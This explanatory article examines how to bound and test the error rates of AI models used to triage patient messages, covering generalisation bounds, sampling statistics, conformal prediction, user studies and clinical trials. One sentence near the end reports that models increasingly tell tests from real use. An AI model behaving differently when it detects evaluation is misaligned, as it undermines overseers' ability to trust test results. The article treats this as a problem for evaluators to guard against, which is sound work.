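Suppose there are 10,000 examples and d is 0.05. A classifier with six weights and a constant, like the one for film reviews, might fit into 200 bits, and the added term is then about 0.08. A language model with 1.75 billion weights of 16 bits each takes 2.8 × 10^10 bits, and the added term is about 985. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous. (For a model chosen without looking at the examples, C is 0 and the term is only 0.012, which is why a held-out test set is so useful.)

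Zhang and colleagues showed how serious the problem is in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017). They took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, replaced the labels with random ones, and trained ordinary image networks on them. One network reached about 86% accuracy on new pictures when trained on the real labels. When trained on the random labels, it fitted them perfectly, but its accuracy on new pictures was about 10%, the same as guessing.

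This rules out explanations based only on the network's size, training procedure and training error, since these were the same for real and random labels, with a training error of zero in both cases. A bound that depends only on these must be at least 90% to hold for the network trained on random labels, so it is also at least 90% for the network trained on real ones. A useful bound therefore has to depend on what the network learned.

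Description length can help distinguish a network that has memorized random labels from one that has learned real regularities. Reliably describing 50,000 random labels with ten options each takes at least about 166,000 bits, so describing a network that reproduces them all takes at least that many. With n = 50,000, the added term is then at least 1.07, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee. A network that has learned real regularities may have a much shorter description, even if its file is just as large.

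Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used this in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024). They trained a model of about GPT-2's size in a restricted way that made its weights easy to compress. The resulting bound guaranteed that the model's most likely next token would be wrong at most about 96% of the time on new documents from the same source. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens would be wrong 99.998% of the time, so the model had provably learned something that applied beyond its training documents. The same calculation for an ordinarily trained model gave a vacuous bound.

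A larger n also shrinks the added term. For the model with 2.8 × 10^10 bits, the term would drop to 0.1 with about a trillion independent examples. Developers train on trillions of tokens, but the tokens in a document depend on one another, so they don't count as independent examples. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues used a theorem that allows for this dependence and got non-vacuous bounds for compressed models as large as LLaMA2-70B. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons why such bounds can improve as models and their training data grow together.

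All three papers bound how well a model predicts the next token on average, for text like its training data. The token-level bounds are narrower because they cover only other possible next tokens after passages in the training data, not new documents. None of these results limits how often a model gives false medical advice. The practice's messages also come from a different source than the training data, so even a much tighter bound of this type might not apply to them.

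### Theorems that hold whatever the mechanism

Theory can make progress before anyone explains how these models work. The generalisation bounds, for example, don't require anyone to understand the compressed weights. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on how often a language model makes false statements, and the proof doesn't depend on the type of network.

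A model that produces only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones. Suppose the training text contains only true statements, and there are V possible true statements and K plausible false ones. We can turn the model into a classifier by calling a statement true if the model produces it with probability above 1/K.

1. Let a be the share of false statements that the classifier wrongly calls true. The model produces each of these with a probability above 1/K, so together they make up at least a share a of its output.
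2. Let b be the share of the training text that consists of true statements the classifier wrongly calls false. If the model is calibrated, statements below the threshold also make up a share b of its output. The true ones among them can account for at most V/K, because there are at most V of them and each has a probability of 1/K or less. The rest must be false.
3. The model's rate of false statements is therefore at least a + b − V/K. On an equal mixture of true and false statements, the classifier's error rate is (a + b)/2.

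This gives the bound:

Rate of false statements ≥ 2 × classification error − V/K − calibration gap

The calibration gap is how far the model departs from the assumption in step 2. Suppose the model is calibrated, the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, and there are 364 false statements for each true one, as with birthdays. Then at least 19.7% of the model's statements are false.

A network cannot work out some facts from other examples, such as a person's birthday from their name, so it must have seen them to classify them. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an approximate lower limit on the error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share seen once matters because it is a good estimate of how many facts the training data missed entirely.

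The theorem applies to models trained only to predict text. Developers then train them further, which can change their calibration, so the 20% figure does not carry over directly to a finished chatbot. The theorem also can show only that some errors are unavoidable under the stated conditions, whereas a deployer wants a guarantee that a particular model makes few of them.

Some theory is therefore possible despite the model's opacity. But opacity is a much greater obstacle to the kind of proof the practice wanted, which covers every message about a stroke, because results about averages are little guide to rare messages. Even if the mechanism were fully understood, someone would still have to define which messages are about a stroke.

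Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers only from a fixed database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never makes a false statement if the database is correct. The theorem's bound doesn't apply to such a program because it isn't calibrated in the required sense. The practice can likewise allow the model that drafts its replies to decline to answer, and count how often it does.

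## Bounding the error rate by sampling

Anyone who can run a model can count how often it fails, even if nobody can explain it or prove anything from its weights. The count can support a bound on the error rate that holds with a stated probability, as long as the test cases resemble those the model handles in deployment.

### The rule of three

Suppose the practice tests a model on n messages, picked independently and at random from those it will receive, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, we set this probability to 5%:

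(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 3,000 trials produce no failures, the practice can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The 95% describes the test procedure. A model that fails more than 0.1% of the time would get through 3,000 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time.

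| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures this rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 300,000 | 10 |

The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if the test contains one failure and 6.3 if it contains two. A supplier that wants to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 and expects one failure should therefore plan for about 470,000 trials.

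The trials also have to be cases where the error in question could occur. To show that the classifier misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages, the practice has to test it on 300 urgent messages and find no misses. If 2% of messages are urgent, a nurse would have to label about 15,000 messages to find that many. The limit of 3/n also assumes that every failure is detected. If a model grader detects only 60% of bad replies, the limit after a run with no detected failures rises to 5/n.

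### Repeated prompts, related items and chosen tests

A test often contains fewer independent trials than it seems to. Suppose a supplier reports 3,000 clean trials but ran 100 messages 30 times each. If the model treats a given message the same way almost every time, the test effectively contains only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is 3% instead of 0.1%.

Asking a model each question several times reduces the variance caused by randomness in its answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of test questions.

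Different questions can also be related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for one model when he treated the questions as independent, and 1.34 points when he allowed for the shared passages. On another reading test, the same correction increased the standard error by only about 10%.

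A formula from survey research estimates how many independent items a test is worth:

Effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of items from each source, and ρ measures how alike the results from one source are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on maths problems built from templates, each of which produces many variants. For the small model he used, ρ was 0.74, so 100 problems from 10 templates are equivalent to 100/7.66, or about 13, independent problems. When he drew such tests repeatedly, the standard deviation of the score was 9.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for 100 problems from 100 templates. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

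The problem was milder for programming tasks from the same software project, with a ρ of about 0.04. Qiu estimated that 40 tasks from two projects gave as much information as about 26 tasks picked at random. He could correct the intervals fairly well by taking ρ from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark. A practice whose test found no failures would also have to take ρ from other data, because it can't estimate ρ without failures.

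No formula can correct for a badly chosen test set. If the supplier wrote the test messages, the limit applies only to messages that the supplier would write. The limit also becomes unreliable if the supplier tests several versions of a model and chooses one that passes. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, so if the supplier tests 20 such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The supplier can avoid this problem by testing the chosen version again on new messages.

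### Recent guidance on error bars

The usual 95% interval for a proportion p observed in n trials is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With no failures, this interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such intervals are usually too narrow on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson method or a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior assumption about the rate and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the Bayesian upper limit after a test with no failures is almost the same as the limit given by the rule of three.

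The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on the statistics of such tests in February 2026. Its summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Running 100 messages 30 times each gives a precise estimate of benchmark accuracy but a much less precise estimate of generalized accuracy, which is what a deployer nearly always needs. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

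The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, publishes advice for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting uncertainty, running each item several times, and using a power analysis to decide how many items are needed. It also recommends adjusting prompts and settings on one set of items and reporting results from another. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but notes that the absolute numbers matter more. A practice that wants to bound a low failure rate should keep far more for the final test. The network builds on a draft that NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, opened for public comment until 31 March 2026.

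### Calibration and declining to answer

A single failure rate is the same for every message, but most classifiers also give a probability with each label. A classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often its labels are correct. For example, about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% probability should be correct.

To measure this, testers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. In this invented example, a model labels 1,000 messages:

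| Average confidence | Messages | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of messages: 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.057. A model can have a low error and still be useless. If 2% of messages are urgent, a program that gives every message a 2% probability of being urgent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help separate urgent messages from the rest. Later training can damage calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the error on a multiple-choice test rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after the training that turned the model into a chatbot.

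If confidence is informative, the practice can let the model decline to answer when its confidence is low and pass those messages to a nurse. Testers measure this with two numbers, the share of messages that the model answers and the error rate among those answers. For the model in the table:

| The model answers | Share answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every message | 100% | 18.7% |
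| The top two groups | 90% | 14.7% |
| Only the top group | 60% | 7.0% |

The practice should choose the cut-off on one set of messages and measure the error rate on another. With 42 errors in 600 answers, the Wilson interval runs from 5.2% to 9.3%. But declining to answer when confidence is low doesn't prevent confident mistakes. A classifier that relies on "as soon as possible" may label a message without the phrase as routine with high confidence.

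Many tests encourage models to guess rather than decline, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues, whose theorem on false statements came up earlier, suggest stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

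### Conformal prediction

Testers may find that a model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Conformal prediction can still turn them into a set of possible labels, with a guaranteed limit on the chance that the set leaves out the right one. Suppose the practice sorts messages into "urgent", "same day" and "routine", and sets that limit at 10%.

1. Nurses label 99 messages that played no part in training. These are the calibration messages.
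2. Each of them gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means the classifier did badly.
3. Software sorts the scores and takes number (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, counting from the smallest. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.70.
4. For a new message, the set contains every label whose score would be 0.70 or less, meaning every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

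| Urgent | Same day | Routine | Resulting set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Urgent |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Urgent, same day |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | All three |

The argument for the guarantee is short. Add the new message's score for its correct label to the 99 calibration scores. If the 100 messages are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the right label if the rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. (Ties can only raise it.)

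This argument holds for any classifier, regardless of how it works or how accurate it is. A poor classifier produces larger sets, and a set of all three labels always contains the right one but gives no information. A smaller allowance requires more calibration messages, so with an allowance of 0.1% instead of 10%, the practice needs at least 999.

The 90% is an average over all messages. If 2% of messages are urgent, the label sets could omit the right label for every urgent message, include it for 92% of the others, and still be right for 0.98 × 0.92 = 90.2% of messages. The practice can prevent this by calibrating on urgent messages alone, but it then needs 99 urgent messages. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. The actual rate varies around 90% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for sets of 99 messages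 and about 1 point for sets of 999.

Exchangeability fails when the inbox changes. If a tenth of new messages are of a kind missing from the calibration set, perhaps because of a new illness, the guarantee for the whole inbox falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If a kind of message has become more common and the practice knows by how much, it can give more weight to calibration messages of that kind, but this doesn't work for kinds missing from the calibration set.

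### Guarantees for free text

Conformal prediction has to be adapted for generated text because a set of all acceptable replies would be endless. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split a reply into separate claims, give each one a confidence score, and delete those below a threshold.

To set the threshold, people check the claims in a set of calibration replies. Each reply's score is the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims. Suppose one reply has claims with confidence 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, and only the claim at 0.70 is false. Its score is just above 0.70. With 99 such replies and a 10% allowance, the threshold is again the 90th smallest score. The probability that every claim left in a new reply is true is then at least 90%.

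In this example the method removes the true claim at 0.60 along with the false one. A reply to a patient could lose the advice to call an ambulance and still satisfy the guarantee. An empty reply would also satisfy it. Mohri and Hashimoto also warn that results for a particular subject or user may differ considerably from the target, and that the guarantee may not hold if the inputs change drastically.

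Deleting claims one at a time causes another problem in reasoning, where a later step may depend on an earlier one. If the method removes the second line of a calculation but keeps the third, the reader can't follow the calculation. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the approach to such cases by requiring that the remaining steps support one another.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

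Some failures would be unacceptable even once in a million uses, and by the rule of three, ruling out that rate would take three million trials without a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from much smaller tests. They estimated the probability that each prompt would produce the unwanted output, which can be tiny but above zero even if the prompt didn't fail in the test.

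These probabilities add up over many uses. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is 63%. But most of the risk often comes from the few worst prompts, so the researchers studied how the highest probability, p, grows with the number of prompts. They found that −ln p falls roughly as a power of that number.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing the failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If p is that chance, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If each of the next two tenfold increases also cuts it by a third, it reaches 4.1 for the worst prompt in 100,000, a probability of 1.7%. In practice, the researchers fitted this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

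One test of the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk from 90,000 prompts, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, the forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

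A factor of ten is a large error for most purposes, and the forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the worst in the test. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the prompts in deployment differ from those in the test, and they note that people who want to misuse a model may adapt to it.

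*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related formula for the chance that at least one of n new queries is riskier than some level:

Chance = 1 − (share of queries at or below that level)^n

If 99.9% of queries are below the level, the chance that 1,000 new queries include at least one above it is also 63%. The experiment used 30% of its 7,725 queries to estimate the risk and 70% to check the forecast. These were 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each, so the effective number of independent queries may be much closer to 309. Qiu reports a similar problem in his own work, where his first split of the maths problems put variants of the same original questions on both sides and made the check less independent than it looked.

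### Whether tested performance can replace an explanation

If sampling can bound a model's error rate, a deployer may not also need to understand the model. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

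London's stronger point is that treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. In a trial among people at high risk of lung cancer, those given vitamin supplements had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. London argues that a blanket preference for simple models is a "lethal prejudice" if a less accurate model causes more missed diagnoses. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate.

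*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argued that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes, at least when the data consist of meaningful features. One example was COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. A few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. Anyone can check the facts these rules use for typing errors, which can go unnoticed in a secret formula with many inputs. Rudin also objected to explaining a black box afterwards, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself, so any other explanation must sometimes be wrong.

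Her case is weaker for text, because a patient's message doesn't come with a list of features like age and previous offences, and a language model designed to be interpretable may still have layers that nobody can read. London also warns that people may mistake the associations in a readable model for causes. For instance, a court can't use the rules for predicting arrests to work out what would prevent the next crime.

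London's comparison with medicines has the same weakness as Mannarswamy and Roy's comparison with vaccines, because a provider can change a language model after the trial. The messages the model receives can also change within weeks, whereas human biology changes slowly, so next year's patients will probably respond to a drug much as those in the trial did. London accepts that patients often differ from trial participants, and he asks for tests on several data sets, trials against current practice, and repeated checks after release. Other philosophers reply that doctors may use an interpretable model better than a more accurate black box, so preferring accuracy alone could also lead to deaths. Whether doctors do so is an empirical question, and experiments on explanations give mixed results.

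London and Rudin disagree less than they seem to, since London opposes a blanket demand for interpretability and Rudin's argument is strongest where an interpretable model is about as accurate as an opaque one. Whose argument a deployer should follow depends largely on whether the assumptions behind sampling hold. London's works well when the task is frequent, the population is stable, the model does not change and people can recognise failures. For example, a radiology department that reads thousands of similar scans a month, and later learns which patients were ill, can measure its error rate directly.

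Rudin's argument is stronger when the test cases may not represent the cases in deployment. She cites a network for reading chest X-rays that used the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine. A test on images from the same hospitals could give an excellent score with a narrow margin of error, and a larger sample would only narrow the margin further. Someone who saw that the model used this word would know to test it at a hospital with different equipment, but would still need that test to find out how many more mistakes the model makes there.

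Rare cases are hard to test by sampling and hard to cover with a rule. If two in every 10,000 messages mention a drooping face, the practice would have to read about 1.5 million messages to collect the 300 it needs to show a miss rate below 1%. It can instead add a simple rule that flags every message containing certain words for a drooping face, whatever the classifier decides. A nurse can read the rule and see that it doesn't cover "one side of my mouth has dropped", but can't tell from it how many patients will describe the symptom that way.

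## Testing with real users and monitoring after release

Counting mistakes on a random sample of messages shows how often a model's outputs are wrong. The model's effect on patients also depends on what people type into it and what they do with its answers. To measure that effect, researchers have to give the model to some people and not to others, and compare how the two groups do.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

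In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having a medical problem and decide what to do about it. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. They got credit for the conditions if at least one was on the doctors' lists.

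The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
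|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people who used them did so about a third of the time. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the model users, which corresponds to a rate of a little under half. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and their choices were right in about 43% of cases overall (random guessing would give 20%). All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

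The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, probably because users had left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

In one case, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The paper presents this as inconsistency, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign that a doctor would have asked about.

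Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant said they followed the advice because the AI "seemed pretty confident".

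The comparison between people and models may be somewhat unfair to the people. One matching condition was enough for credit, and a model given the full scenario may have listed more conditions than a typical participant. That can't explain why people with a model did worse than the control group, though, because the researchers scored both groups the same way.

The study has other limits. The participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or panic. The data are from August to October 2024, so all three models are several generations old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues expect them to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit.

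### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real users would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. In several cases, a model answered over 80% of the questions on a condition correctly, but fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer in the matching scenario. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so they did not show which scenarios users would find hardest.

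An exam question contains all the information needed to answer it, and nobody has to act on the answer. It therefore tests medical knowledge, which the models already had, but not whether a model can get the information it needs from a worried person or make clear which of its suggestions matters most.

Simulated patients did not predict real users' results much better. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, in 300 conversations overall. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

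Simulated patients also varied less than people. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Perhaps this is because the same model played every patient and read the same scenario each time, which made the ten conversations more like repeat visits from one patient. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than another, real people did only about 2 or 3 points better at choosing a course of action and no better at naming conditions.

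### How much accuracy each step loses

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the data from this experiment to estimate where accuracy was lost, starting from the benchmark result and making the conditions more realistic one step at a time.

| Conditions | Relevant condition named | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
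| The model reads the doctors' full description | 95% | |
| The model reads one message in a participant's own words | 83% | 12 |
| The participant and the model exchange several messages | 64% | 19 |
| The participant gives the final answer | 34% | 30 |

They call the benchmark's reliance on doctors' wording and single messages "task assumptions", because researchers can test them using only a collection of conversations. These account for 31 of the 61 points. The remaining 30 come from an "outcome assumption" that people will act on a correct answer. No benchmark can test this, because it concerns what people do after the conversation ends.

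Longer conversations did worse than single messages, even though they give people a chance to add details. One possible reason is that some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, and got narrow answers.

The size of each share depends on the order of the steps. In the table, participants gave a correct final answer in 34 cases for every 64 in which the model had mentioned one, or about 53%. Suppose this ratio stays the same whatever the model reads. If we first let people make the decision while the model still reads the doctors' description, accuracy falls from 95% to 34/64 × 95%, or about 50.5%. People's decisions then account for 44.5 of the 61 points, and wording and longer conversations account for only 16.5, so the steps are no longer close to equal.

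The shares also depend on how researchers measure each step. In Bean and colleagues' own figures, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average, not 64%. Using 69% would reduce the loss from longer conversations to 14 points and increase the loss from people's decisions to 35. Raman and colleagues describe their division as an approximation for deciding what to test first. The numbers come from one experiment with ten scenarios and three old models, and Raman and colleagues warn that they may not apply elsewhere.

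### Testing the assumptions in stages

Raman and colleagues propose testing these assumptions before release, starting with the cheapest.

| Stage | Data needed |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the benchmark's assumptions with the planned use | A description of who wrote the examples, whether they are complete, who makes the final decision and what outcome counts |
| 2. Collect examples of real use | Messages from real users, including whole conversations |
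| 3. Test the model on them, and improve it if its performance drops | Correct answers for those messages and conversations |
| 4. Rank the assumptions about people's behaviour by importance | Published studies and the judgement of people who know the field |
| 5. Test the most important of these | Experiments in which people make the decisions, or a randomised trial that measures real outcomes |

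The medical practice might use a few hundred messages from its own inbox for the second and third stages. At the fourth stage, it might decide that the biggest uncertainty is whether nurses act on the flags, so the fifth would be a trial with nurses.

Raman and colleagues argue that the cost is manageable, because testing the task assumptions takes only a small sample of real use, and expensive trials are needed only where the literature leaves an important question open. But a small sample can easily fail to detect a large drop in performance. If a model is right on 90% of benchmark questions and on 24 of 30 real messages (80%), the difference could be due to chance, but the real rate could also be far below 90%. Nobody has yet shown that organisations using this procedure make better deployment decisions.

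### Trials with health workers

Professionals might use a model's advice better than the public does. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. The clinicians were mostly clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda randomly gave about half of them AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the patient's notes as the clinician writes them. The tool shows a green mark for no concern, a yellow one with advice, or a red alert that the clinician must read before continuing, and the clinician still makes every decision.

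A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI Consult tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. The published figures imply that the raters saw diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it.

It is unclear whether patients benefited from the improvement. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, also funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. The raters often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. Since they didn't know which group a record came from, their disagreement probably made the measured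 effect noisier rather than larger.

A more serious problem is that the doctors were judging written records. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. A trial in Nigeria shows that this concern is realistic. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, gave health workers at two outpatient clinics feedback from a language model and measured the results in several ways:

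- The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were highly satisfied with the advice, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a database of randomised trials in economics.
- Academic doctors who reviewed some of the notes, without knowing which had AI assistance, preferred the plans made with it.
- Doctors at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.
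- Laboratory tests gave mixed results. With the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and they did not detect significantly more cases.

A review of the notes alone would have made the tool look successful. The health workers also had difficulty telling good advice from bad. In a World Bank version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues report that the workers were only slightly more likely to follow a recommendation that agreed with the clinic doctor's decision than one that didn't.

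A second trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports that 103 clinical officers in 16 facilities, about half of them with the tool, treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts then judged whether the treatment had failed within 14 days. The medical news site ReachMD gives failure rates of 2.2% with AI assistance and 2.0% without. The University of Birmingham, which helped run the trial, emphasises in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that the tool was safe and improved clinicians' decisions.

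These results are consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm. If the groups were equal in size, a simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with AI to 0.8 points more, and accounting for each clinician having seen many patients would widen it. The tool could therefore be preventing nearly a fifth of treatment failures without the trial detecting it. Rare but important cases can also have little effect on an average. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

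Unlike the chatbots in the British experiment, AI Consult reads the notes directly, so the user doesn't have to decide what to tell it, and its users have medical training. These differences may explain why clinicians made fewer errors with it, though the Nigerian results show that training does not always solve the problem.

The trial published in summer 2026 used GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. Penda designed the tool to work with other models and would have good reason to switch to a better one. But a better model might raise different alerts, and clinicians might react differently to them, so the trial does not show how a new version would perform.

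### Releasing the model in steps

Phased release, which Mannarswamy and Roy proposed in 2018, lets a deployer find problems while they affect few people. Korom and colleagues describe how Penda carried out a phased release.

Penda started with an early version of AI Consult that clinicians had to request. Penda's quality team scored the advice in 100 random cases from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One case didn't have enough notes to score, and the other 99 scored 3 or higher. By the rule of three, 99 cases without harmful advice are compatible with a rate of harmful advice of up to about 3%, which would mean 12,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year. The audit justified further testing but did not show that harmful advice was rare.

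A deployer can then run the model silently beside the existing process, logging its outputs on live cases without showing them to staff. The medical practice could do this for six weeks while its nurses read messages in order of arrival as usual, so a wrong label couldn't harm anyone. At 500 messages a week, it would collect 3,000, about 60 of them urgent if the base rate is 2%. The practice would learn its real base rate, the classifier's precision on its own inbox and how often the classifier returns no answer.

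Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests before release less reliable. Silent running reduces this problem because a model processing live messages has few clues that nobody is acting on its answers. But silent running can't show how nurses will respond to the flags.

That requires a limited release. In January 2025, Penda gave its new version to about half of the clinicians at each clinic and ran it silently for the others. For both groups, it tracked the share of visits in which the model's last check still produced a red alert. If clinicians with the tool were acting on the alerts, the share should have been much lower in their group. At first it was 35–40% in both groups, although Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were generally good.

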